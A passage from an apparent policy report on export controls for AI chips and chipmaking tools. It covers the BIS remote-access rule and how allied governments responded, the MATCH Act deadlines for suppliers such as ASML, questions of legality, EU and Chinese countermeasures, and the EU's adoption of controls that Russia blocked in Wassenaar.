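BIS also said that some of the rentals were already illegal before the new rule. Since October 2023, companies have needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says the requirement always covered data centers where a Chinese company was the indirect purchaser or remotely used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that violated the requirement to report themselves.

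The new interpretation does not cover a data center that rents a tenth of its capacity to a Chinese customer, so the National Law Review exaggerates somewhat when it mocks the interpretation as a retroactive ban on renting. But a company that built a site mainly for ByteDance in 2024, relying on BIS's published advice about cloud services, may now have to disclose a violation it did not know about.

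BIS's legal authority is also uncertain. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the new rule but says the Commerce Department's lawyers concluded in the mid-2000s that it could not license computing power. BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power but has not become law. If a court rejected BIS's interpretation, any government that had copied the rule would be enforcing a control that the United States could not.

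### Five governments respond

Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 17 that his government could facilitate American checks on companies there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He also said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it acts against businesses that use Singapore to get around them. The offer is useful because BIS needs such help to investigate abroad, but it is of limited use against smuggling. NVIDIA recorded 22% of its revenue as sales to Singapore, but only about 1% of its chips were used there, and most of the others sold to Singapore never entered the country.

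Malaysia's government went further and promised to tell data center operators not to host or serve companies that Washington had blacklisted, which comes close to applying the Entity List inside Malaysia. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia had required its own permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. It also has the most to lose. In the worst case considered by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, the rule would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points.

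Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to scrutinize data centers that import advanced chips and to act against re-exports. Thailand had begun tightening before BIS listed it. The Nation Thailand's *Thailand Crackdown* reports that in May 2026 the country's investment board announced closer customs checks to stop chips from passing through to China. The board also said that Thailand must stay neutral and align its policies with both powers.

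Indonesia was less receptive at first. The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026) reports that its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said Indonesia's use of AI chips broke no international law and described the country as nonaligned. Ten days later she announced a common position across ministries, talks with Washington, and stronger oversight of data centers. Jawa Pos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) reports that she asked operators to find out who their customers are and what they use the computing power for, which is much of what BIS wants to know.

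Brazilian officials told Folha de Pernambuco that they might contest the rule or negotiate, but acknowledged that American control over the chip supply gives Washington great influence (*Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*). The Brazilian software association ABES complained about the exemption for American-owned buyers, which could put Brazilian cloud companies at a disadvantage to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026).

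In the first weeks, the four Southeast Asian governments offered checks, information or talks, but none announced that it would write the new American limits on remote access into its own law. These commitments are easy to make and withdraw. They also came from countries that need licenses now, so they are better evidence of American leverage than of agreement with American policy.

### Suppliers and lenders

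Companies reacted faster than governments. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* cites a November 26 *Financial Times* report that NVIDIA had told Dell, Supermicro and other partners not to deliver AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries while NVIDIA worked out how to comply. The 90 days had started, but Washington had still not clearly explained how cloud companies should apply for licenses.

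Banks are also scrutinizing chip purchases more closely. Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company, signed a loan agreement for up to $3.1 billion in September to pay for NVIDIA hardware. Reuters reports that the lenders now want to know whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia and what happens if Washington delays, refuses or withdraws a license (*New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). Zankore has not yet drawn any of the money. A Singapore lawyer told Reuters that lenders may require proof of a license before they release funds.

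A bank that refuses to finance chips without a US license enforces the American rule whether or not the local government agrees with it. This kind of compliance could last, since a loan runs for years and the bank wants the chips to stay legal throughout. But it depends on the bank believing Washington will keep and enforce the rule. If licenses become a formality, banks will probably drop the extra checks.

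The rule also affects allies that BIS did not list. Lenders are asking whether PaleBlueDot, a Californian cloud company, needs a license for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not cover data centers in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Virginia. It expects BIS to clarify this, but until then a South Korean official could fairly ask why renting to a Chinese customer is riskier in Korea than in the United States.

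### Is it worth matching a policy that keeps changing?

| American policy | How long it lasted | What Washington did next |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | Four months | Dropped it, then replaced it 18 months later |
| License requirement that stopped H20 sales (April 2025) | Four months | Granted some licenses |
| Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | Six weeks | Suspended it in a deal with China |
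| Presumption of denial for chips like the H200 (October 2022) | More than three years | Moved to case-by-case review |

A government that copies an American control takes on most of the burden early. It has to draft the law, give up sales and risk Chinese retaliation, and it benefits only if the control lasts. The EU needs about 11 months to turn an agreed Wassenaar list into law. If it had started copying any of the first three policies in the table on the day Washington announced it, Washington would have changed the policy before the EU finished.

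The rare earths deal makes the problem worse, because China had enough leverage to make Washington suspend a control and may have enough to do so again. An allied government could anger Beijing over a restriction that Washington later trades away for something that helps only the United States. Companies face a similar risk. Okun and Viterale, in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, cite China's May 2025 warning that companies applying American restrictions on Huawei's chips could violate Chinese law.

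Signals since November have also been mixed. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favors selling advanced chips to China, resigned shortly before the new rule, during a scandal over a customer accused of diverting chints there. He returned on November 23 after Trump lobbied for him, and ChinaTalk now doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. On November 16, BIS exempted American companies that build data centers abroad from the new license requirement for the five countries. Four days later, Trump threatened those same companies with a "tremendous tax", according to The Jakarta Post's *Trump vows to punish US firms building data centers abroad* (2026). Other governments could sensibly wait for US policy to settle, as China says it is doing. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient while the United States "tries to decide what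 they want to do", according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

There is still a good case for quick changes, because AI chips improve so fast that any fixed threshold soon becomes too strict or too loose. BIS needed only a year to cover NVIDIA's H800. It could also drop the 2025 framework on its own, whereas removing a mistaken entry from the Wassenaar list would require every member's consent. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, written in 2022, described the original choice as acting alone immediately or taking longer to win over allies. By acting alone, Washington immediately gained worldwide reach over finished AI chips.

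This is a better argument for the freedom to correct a threshold than for how Washington used that freedom. The Affiliates Rule changed, but not because BIS had found a technical mistake in it. BIS was also slow to act on remote access. Patel and others were already discussing Chinese rentals in Malaysia in January 2025, and the government then went 18 months without replacing the framework it had dropped. An uncontested Wassenaar proposal takes about 20 months to become European law, so acting alone saved very little time on this problem.

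There is little evidence that reversals have discouraged other governments. Southeast Asian governments were avoiding a choice between Washington and Beijing long before 2025, and Japan had already declined to copy the presumption of denial in 2023. The EU moved closer to American policy in November 2026, when it adopted the same chip thresholds that BIS had used for three years. Those thresholds were among the most stable parts of the American system, and the Trump administration has kept most of the October 2022 restrictions.

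The reversals probably affect which American rules other governments copy more than whether they cooperate at all. Adding an item to a control list is fairly safe, because officials can grant more or fewer licenses for it as American policy changes. A presumption of denial, a list of banned Chinese companies or a limit on cloud services is riskier, because it commits a government to a position that Washington may abandon. Other governments will soon have more evidence of where American policy is heading. The Affiliates Rule returns on January 10, 2027 unless BIS suspends it again, and in mid-February BIS will have to decide what to do about data centers that still have Chinese customers and no license.

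## What happens when Washington gives its allies a deadline?

Allied governments have kept weaker controls on chipmaking tools than the United States, and no American law sets a deadline for them to catch up. In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries a few months to match American controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on their companies. By early December the bill was close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill.

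The bill would also make American policy harder to reverse, which might reassure allies who have watched Washington drop its own rules. Congress could still amend either version, and the House version would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk's description of the resulting controls as almost immutable is too strong for the House version.

### What allies would have to match

The US House of Representatives' March draft of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the US Senate's version (2026) have the same basic design. Both would deny certain tools to almost every buyer in China, and deny certain Chinese plants almost all goods with an American link.

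The countrywide ban covers all immersion DUV scanners, cryogenic etchers, machines that deposit cobalt, and tools for making through-silicon vias (the vertical wires that connect stacked memory chips). It exempts plants that foreign companies already own in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

The Senate bill's ban on supplying particular plants covers any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips. It also covers every Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC plant, even those that make only older chips. (The bill identifies the last three companies by citing a 2022 law. *The NDAA Includes Prohibitions Targeting Semiconductors Similar to Section 889*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that law.) Chinese toolmakers are also on the list, so they would lose access to foreign parts for their machines.

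The definition of an American link is as broad as BIS has ever made it. It includes foreign goods with any American content, and foreign goods containing chips presumed to have been made partly with American equipment. Congress would turn the presumption behind Red Flag 26 into law.

The Senate bill would work like this:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the tools and plants that the bill covers.

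2. Meanwhile they negotiate with supplier countries, and after 90 days they brief Congress on progress and on incentives they could offer.

3. By day 150, Commerce applies the full restrictions to American-made tools, and officials certify whether each supplier country has matched them.

4. Officials can extend the certification deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the country is taking verifiable steps to comply.

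5. If a country has not matched the controls and officials certify that diplomacy has failed, Commerce claims jurisdiction over its tools and restricts its companies' sales and servicing.

6. Commerce may lift these restrictions if the country later adopts equivalent controls, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the country has weakened its own.

Servicing includes repairs, calibration, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether in the fab or remotely. An ASML engineer in Veldhoven could therefore need a license to troubleshoot a scanner in Shanghai by video call.

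The House softened its version before the committee vote. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies more time and officials more room to approve sales:

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| License applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
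| Servicing at covered plants | License required, with a policy of denial | License required |
| Companies covered by name or by reference | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The bills also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the Senate bill, American controls apply in a particular country only after officials certify that diplomacy with it has failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. Under the House substitute, the controls take effect unless officials certify that every supplier country has complied. An administration that wanted to spare the Netherlands could therefore do so more easily under the Senate bill, despite its shorter deadline.

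The House text also lets Commerce go beyond the FDPR by removing the license exemptions that 33 allied countries now have, or by restricting how foreign toolmakers use American components. The text mentions deep ultraviolet light sources as a possible target. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes these in San Diego, so Commerce could forbid their use in scanners for China without having to treat a Dutch scanner as an American product.

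### From committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on April 22, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It also adopted a further amendment by the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that lawmakers dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etchers, leaving DUV lithography as the only countrywide ban. The House substitute was broader, because it also covered the other tools in two existing American control entries.

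In June Baumgartner proposed adding the bill to the defense bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 240-day period but told officials to consult allies when choosing which tools to cover. It also let officials keep their certifications confidential. That could help a government that was willing to tighten its controls but did not want Beijing to see how far, much as CoCom's secrecy once did.

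On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in the final defense package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Both chambers still have to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. According to people familiar with the negotiations, companies would now need American permission to service restricted tools, instead of facing an outright ban.

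Reports differ on the deadline in the latest version of the bill. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a summary of a Politico report, gives 150 days, while Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives eight months. If Trump signed the bill on December 20, allies would have until May 19, 2027 under the first deadline and until about August 17 under the second, before any extension.

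### Do allies need a push or disagree?

Supporters say that no supplier wants to give up Chinese sales while others keep selling. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second largest and America's third largest. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation accuses foreign suppliers in the same document of free riding on American restrictions.

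A simple game with invented numbers shows when a threat would help. Suppose two countries make the same chipmaking tool. Each earns 10 from China if both sell, or 16 if it sells alone. China's chipmaking reduces each country's security by 12, whether one or both supplied the tools.

| Your country | The other country sells | The other country stops |
|---|---|---|
| Sells | 10 − 12 = −2 | 16 − 12 = 4 |
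| Stops | −12 | 0 |

Your country does better by selling, whether or not the other country does. The same is true for the other country, so both sell and each gets −2, though both would prefer to stop and get 0. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If Washington credibly threatens to impose a loss of more than 10 on any country that sells, both stop and are better off.

Now suppose the two governments think the security cost is only 4. If both sell, each gets 6, more than the 0 each would get if both stopped. A threatened loss of more than 12 would still make both stop, but it would leave them worse off by their own estimate. Whether the MATCH Act solves a coordination problem or just overrides the allies depends on which of these cases is closer to reality.

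The answer probably varies by machine. In etching, American and Japanese companies compete directly, so Tokyo Electron can pick up orders that Lam Research has to refuse. But ASML makes most of the world's immersion scanners, so if the Dutch government thought these sales were too dangerous, it could stop most of them without waiting for other countries. Its refusal to do so suggests that it values the security benefit less than Washington does, or cares more about making its own decision.

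The risk of Chinese retaliation also makes it hard for allies to coordinate, because the first to tighten its controls may face it alone. A common deadline would spread the blame among them and let each government tell Beijing that Washington had left it no choice.

The Dutch are not using the bill this way, at least in public. On November 25 the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands was focused on stopping the bill (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the Netherlands could not accept it (Omroep Brabant, *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*). He argues that the Dutch government should decide what Dutch companies may export.

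The objections are only weak evidence that the threat will fail. Until the bill passes, lobbying against it is easier than obeying it. Even a government that expected to give in would have good reason to object loudly first, especially in Beijing.

Japan has been quieter. Digi24 reports that Japanese officials and companies worry about how much the bill covers, but hope that lobbying will remove its harshest provisions. Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does, so Japan's restraint doesn't mean it has less to lose. Japan may think private lobbying works better, or object less to the bill's purpose. Neither explanation makes it likely that Japan would lead a joint refusal.

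Opponents in Washington say a deadline weakens the president's bargaining position. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the conservative newsletter Amuse on X, imagines the Dutch offering to immediately stop servicing the best scanners at several advanced Chinese fabs in exchange for keeping case-by-case licensing for older factories. Trump might consider this a good deal, but the bill would let him accept it only if it had the same practical effect as American controls. Allies with nothing else to offer would then have more reason to wait and see whether Washington enforces the law.

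The argument is fair, but it depends on the administration trying to get such a deal. This administration has left its tool controls largely unchanged, and nobody was asking the Dutch for the concession imagined in the newsletter. According to Digi24, when the Europeans complained about the bill, the White House replied that it was Congress's idea and that the administration hadn't wanted it.

### What ASML could lose

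Estimates of ASML's losses look contradictory because they measure different things:

| Estimated loss | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|
| $1 billion to $1.5 billion | Servicing in China |
| 10% of expected 2028 revenue | The proposed controls, as estimated by JPMorgan |
| 14% to 15% of revenue | A full ban, as estimated by ASML's finance chief |
| Up to $9 billion | All sales in China |

The first and last figures come from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The $9 billion is an upper limit because the bill exempts existing foreign-owned fabs and does not ban every kind of ASML machine. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, down from 29.1% in 2025. If the share stayed near 20%, ASML would lose almost three-quarters of that business under the finance chief's estimate and half under JPMorgan's. On these figures, servicing is worth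 less than 5% of ASML's revenue, so the 14% to 15% must include lost machine sales.

Two counts of the DUV machines already in China are compatible because both are minimums. IO+ reports that more than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese fabs, while Hindustan Times gives an estimate of at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. The counts also fit IO+'s report that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of these machines between 2024 and early 2026. If they added about 170 machines in that time, the average price was around $75 million, which is plausible for an immersion scanner but far too high for an older dry one. The counts therefore probably leave out the older DUV machines that ASML also sells.

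A sales ban would leave these machines where they are. Chinese fabs can make advanced chips on them, but only about 40% of the chips work, compared with the usual 80%, according to industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with these tools. A ban on new scanners would limit how many such chips China can make, while the servicing rules would affect how long the existing machines keep working. The servicing provision has been softened, and if the final law requires a license without a policy of denial, its effect on existing fabs will depend on the officials who review the applications.

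The bill would also affect chips that have little to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. A wider ban would bring them more customers, though they still have little lithography equipment to sell.

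### Is it legal?

Under international law, a state can regulate conduct abroad only if it has a genuine connection to that conduct, usually through territory or nationality. The United States has neither connection when a Dutch company repairs a Dutch machine in Shanghai.

Defenders of American controls can appeal to the protective principle, which lets a state regulate what foreigners do abroad when their conduct is directed against its security or a few other vital interests. The standard examples are espionage, counterfeiting the state's currency and forging its official documents. Critics say that an ordinary commercial sale is not directed against anyone, and that if security were defined loosely enough to cover one, a government could regulate almost all trade. Teter concluded in a 2026 comment that the Entity List versions of the FDPR had probably grown too broad for international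 law.

During the 1982 pipeline dispute, Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, refused to deliver seismic equipment to a French customer because the equipment was bound for the Soviet Union. A court in The Hague ruled that neither nationality nor the protective principle justified the American ban, and ordered the company to deliver.

Defenders of the controls can reply on national security grounds that advanced chips can improve weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks, and threaten the United States much more than forged banknotes do. They can add that companies accept conditions when they buy American technology, and that Washington may refuse to supply companies that break them. These arguments are strong for a scanner sold to a fab that makes chips for the Chinese military, but weaker for one sold to a maker of car chips, particularly if the scanner's only American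 link is a commodity controller chip. Washington's decision to license H200 sales to China also makes it harder to treat every such sale as a threat.

Critics also argue that, under American law, BIS cannot create jurisdiction just by writing a rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" but does not define how far that jurisdiction extends. BIS can answer that Congress passed the act long after the first FDPR and did not abolish the rule. The MATCH Act would weaken the critics' argument further, because Congress would be ordering Commerce to establish jurisdiction over allied tools.

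Courts are unlikely to help foreign companies much. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the law under which companies challenge federal regulations, and the House version of the MATCH Act includes the same exemption. American judges also follow a clear statute even when it conflicts with international law. China complained to the World Trade Organization about American chip controls in December 2022, but the organization's appeals body has not functioned since 2019, so the losing side can block a ruling by appealing it. A Dutch court could again order a company to deliver, but could not protect it from losing its American supplies.

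The same barriers would make it hard to force Commerce to enforce the MATCH Act. Amuse on X reports that if the bill passes, Sjoerdsma's government will ask the administration not to enforce it. Such a request may be more promising than a lawsuit.

### Europe's two defenses

The European Union's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, unless the European Commission permits it. Companies can also sue to recover losses those laws cause. The Commission can add a law to the annex unless the European Parliament or member governments object, so it could add the MATCH Act fairly quickly.

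When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU used a law that forbids European companies to comply with them. Large companies, including the French oil company Total, left Iran anyway because they needed American banks and customers. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that judges must consider how much a company would lose before forcing it to keep an Iranian customer, which makes the law easier on companies but less effective.

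The statute could leave ASML worse off. The company would face European penalties if it obeyed Washington, and it would lose its San Diego light sources if it did not, because European law cannot make an American factory ship them. The statute also gives ASML no right to sell a machine without a Dutch license, so the Dutch government could still satisfy Washington by refusing the license.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, targets the foreign government instead. It applies when a country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or one of its members adopt a particular policy. A threat to restrict ASML unless the Netherlands changes its export controls fits this definition closely. The EU could respond with tariffs, limits on American services or exclusion from public contracts.

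The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument would be slow to use. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred. That formal finding could take about six months, longer than the Senate's deadline for allies, and the EU would then have to try negotiation before it could retaliate.

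A fight over ASML could also be very expensive for the EU, which exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, many times what ASML earns in China. In 2025 the EU and Trump agreed to limit tariffs under the Turnberry agreement, but Washington has still not fully delivered the promised relief on steel and aluminum. A fight could put the whole agreement at risk.

The EU's behavior so far suggests it wants to avoid this. Its trade ministers backed the Dutch, and TV3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją* reports that the French minister, Nicolas Forissier, promised a response if the bill hurt companies such as ASML. But Digi24 reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, privately asked the ministers to be discreet so as not to provoke Washington. If the EU were about to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, it would want Washington to know.

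ASML may be Europe's strongest leverage, because American fabs can't make leading-edge chips without its EUV machines. The Dutch could threaten to delay those exports, but the threat is useful only if they never have to carry it out. A delay would hurt ASML's sales to its non-Chinese customers, which bring in about 80% of its revenue, and would confirm the fear in Washington that the Netherlands is an unreliable supplier.

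### China copies the American method

China objected to the bill long before it neared passage. In July, when lawmakers moved to put it in the defense bill, Beijing called the American measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It has since called the MATCH Act "technological terrorism". But China had already written its own extraterritorial controls, which closely resemble the American ones.

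The rare-earth controls that China announced in October 2025 also covered goods made abroad. The rules would have required a Chinese license to ship specified foreign-made products, such as magnets, between two other countries:

| | United States | China's October 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic content that triggers control | Usually 25% of value, but zero for some tools | 0.1% of value |
| Foreign goods made with domestic technology | Covered by the FDPR | Covered if made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
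| Companies at least half owned by listed ones | Covered by the suspended Affiliates Rule | Applications generally refused |
| Advanced chipmaking | Presumption of denial for many sales to China | Case-by-case review |

Suppose a German company makes a €1,000 magnet containing €2 of controlled Chinese dysprosium, a metal that helps magnets withstand heat. The dysprosium is 0.2% of the magnet's value, which is above the threshold, so the company would have needed China's permission to send the magnet to a Dutch supplier of ASML. ASML's scanners use powerful magnets in the motors that move the wafer, so a wait for that permission could delay a scanner bound for Arizona.

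China has the leverage to enforce such a rule because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. A company that ignored the rule could lose its supply, much as a foundry that ignored the FDPR could lose its American tools. China would have trouble tracing all of the material through foreign factories, as Washington does with chips.

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called China's rules a power grab over global supply chains. European officials could have said the same about the MATCH Act. If a small amount of American technology gives Washington authority over a Dutch scanner, it is hard to explain why a small amount of Chinese metal should not give Beijing authority over a German magnet. The protective principle does not settle this question, because each government decides for itself what threatens its security.

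China suspended these rules in the deal that also suspended the Affiliates Rule, and both suspensions end on January 10, 2027, months before any MATCH deadline. If the bill becomes law, Beijing could let its suspension lapse rather than design a new response.

Beijing can also pressure companies directly. IO+ reports that in 2026 China adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML would risk those penalties if it obeyed American law and stopped servicing a scanner in China because Washington refused a license. It would probably still obey, because it needs American components for the machines it sells everywhere else. Beijing also has reason to be careful with ASML, since Chinese fabs need its parts and engineers.

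Other European industries have less protection. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen, saying it feared the company's technology and production would move to China. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China, and European carmakers warned they might have to stop production. Exports resumed after Trump and Xi reached their deal, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

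Nexperia's chips are far simpler than anything the MATCH Act covers, but China used them against carmakers who had no part in the dispute. If the Dutch government matched American controls, it would have to expect similar pressure and might again depend on Washington to negotiate a way out. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15.

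## Can like-minded states coordinate without full consensus?

Governments that want to control the same goods can each write the same entry into their own law at about the same time, without waiting for Russia's consent or an American deadline. When Russia has blocked the entry in the Wassenaar Arrangement, this practice is known as "Wassenaar minus one". By the end of 2025, the practice had put powerful AI chips on the European Union's common control list.

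### Adopting what Russia blocked

If Russia objects to a proposal in Vienna, other governments that support it can still adopt the experts' detailed draft at home.

Many like-minded states coordinated export controls without full consensus in 2024. France restricted exports of quantum computing and advanced chip items in February, according to CSIS. Britain followed in March, Canada in June, Italy in July, and Spain and Australia in August. The United States introduced its controls on September 6, and the Netherlands, Japan, Finland and Norway had joined by early October.

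Washington restricted exports of AI chips in 2022 and then asked its allies to follow. With quantum computers, six governments adopted controls before Washington did. This is good evidence that allies will adopt some controls without a threat, though American officials had discussed these with them at length beforehand. The allies were also giving up little, since world trade in quantum computers was still tiny.

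Separate national control lists caused problems inside the EU. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven member states with their own lists, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, and notes that the lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. Goods move freely within the EU, so a company could send an item from a country that controls it to one that doesn't, and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice president of the European Commission, gave this as a reason for a single list.

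EU law already had a partial remedy. A government can, but does not have to, require a license for an item on another member's national list. The Commission publishes all the lists together to make this easier, most recently in July 2026 (Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026)).

### The American license exception

The United States rewarded countries that adopted the same controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) required a license to export certain goods and technology to any country, even close allies. The items included quantum computers, some chipmaking tools, metal 3D printers, and technology for gate-all-around transistors. The rule also created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which removes the license requirement for exports to countries that control the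 same items.

A government qualifies by adopting a national control with technical limits equivalent to the American ones. BIS then adds the country to a public table, item by item, so a country can qualify for etching tools but not for 3D printers. A government does not have to refuse sales to China to qualify.

Suppose an American company wants to export one of the listed dry etching machines.

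1. If the buyer is in Germany, which controls the same machine, the company needs no individual license.

2. If the buyer is in South Korea, the company has to apply, but BIS presumes that it will approve the sale. (It does so for a group of countries made up mostly of Wassenaar members.)

3. If the buyer is in Singapore, BIS decides case by case.

4. If the buyer is in China, BIS presumes that it will refuse.

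The exception therefore mainly saves companies time and paperwork. Fortune (2024) described easier licensing as an incentive for countries to join the American side, but the incentive is weak for a country like South Korea, whose companies would probably get the machine anyway.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) listed 14 countries by December 2, 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia and Spain.

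| Item | Countries that qualified |
|---|---|
| Quantum computers, scanning electron microscopes, certain dry etching tools | All 14 |
| Technology for gate-all-around transistors | All except New Zealand |
| Cryogenic coolers for quantum computers | Britain, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway |
| Metal 3D printers and EUV masks | Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway |

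Even for these 14, the rules were not entirely clear. In April 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.24 Implemented Export Control (IEC)* (2024) still referred to the table of September 17, 2024. BIS had added Norway, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia after that date, so an exporter to one of those countries had reason to ask which version of the table applied.

The license exception does not cover AI accelerators or immersion DUV scanners, the items that matter most in the dispute over China. It has one advantage over the later exemption for 33 countries from American rules on foreign-made tools. A country gets the license exception only for controls it has actually adopted, whereas BIS granted the exemption largely because governments had the authority to control the tools.

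### How the EU got around the veto

The EU updates its common list every year, and until 2025 it generally copied what the international regimes had agreed. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) calls 2025 a turning point. On September 8 of that year, the Commission adopted an update that also included quantum technology, chipmaking tools and advanced chips that Wassenaar had never listed.

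Its legal basis was Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation. This lets the Commission amend the list to match commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the international regimes. The Commission reasoned that a government can accept a commitment as a Wassenaar member even if the regime as a whole has not adopted it. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) gives the sequence:

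1. On May 23, 2025, the member states told the Commission that all 27 had accepted further commitments.

2. On June 5 the Commission sent the relevant documents to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, and a week later it consulted national export control experts.

3. On September 8 it adopted the new list, which gave Parliament and the Council two months to object.

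4. Neither stopped it, and the list took effect on November 15.

The process took just under six months, compared with about 20 months for an uncontested Wassenaar proposal. The comparison slightly overstates the EU's speed, because governments had already discussed many of the entries in Vienna. But the EU has since repeated the process. Member states accepted a second set of commitments on April 15, 2026, and the resulting controls took effect on November 20.

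The weak point in the legal argument is Cyprus, which is in the EU but not in Wassenaar. It is hard to see how Cyprus could have accepted anything as a Wassenaar member. Since all 27 governments went along with the argument, a court will probably examine it only if an exporter sues.

No member state held out against the EU's 2025 dual-use update, but SIPRI finds that governments worried about losing control of national export policy resisted some of that year's related proposals on military equipment. The dual-use update was easier to accept because national authorities still decide every license application.

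Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* reports that observers urged caution because China restricts exports of critical minerals. It also describes the counterargument that a common European control protects individual countries from facing foreign pressure alone, as the Netherlands did over ASML.

A common list also makes a control harder to abandon. The Netherlands had restricted ASML's best immersion scanners since 2023, so adding them to the EU list changed little for the company. But it meant that a later Dutch government could no longer remove the license requirement by itself, although it could still approve more applications.

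The EU can also loosen its own entries without Russia's agreement. The National Law Review reports that in November 2026 the EU stopped controlling some of the technology for developing, making and using quantum computers but kept the computers themselves on the list.

### Do these lists cover AI accelerators?

The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. TPP is calculated from the chip's speed and the bit length of its operations, as in the American rules.

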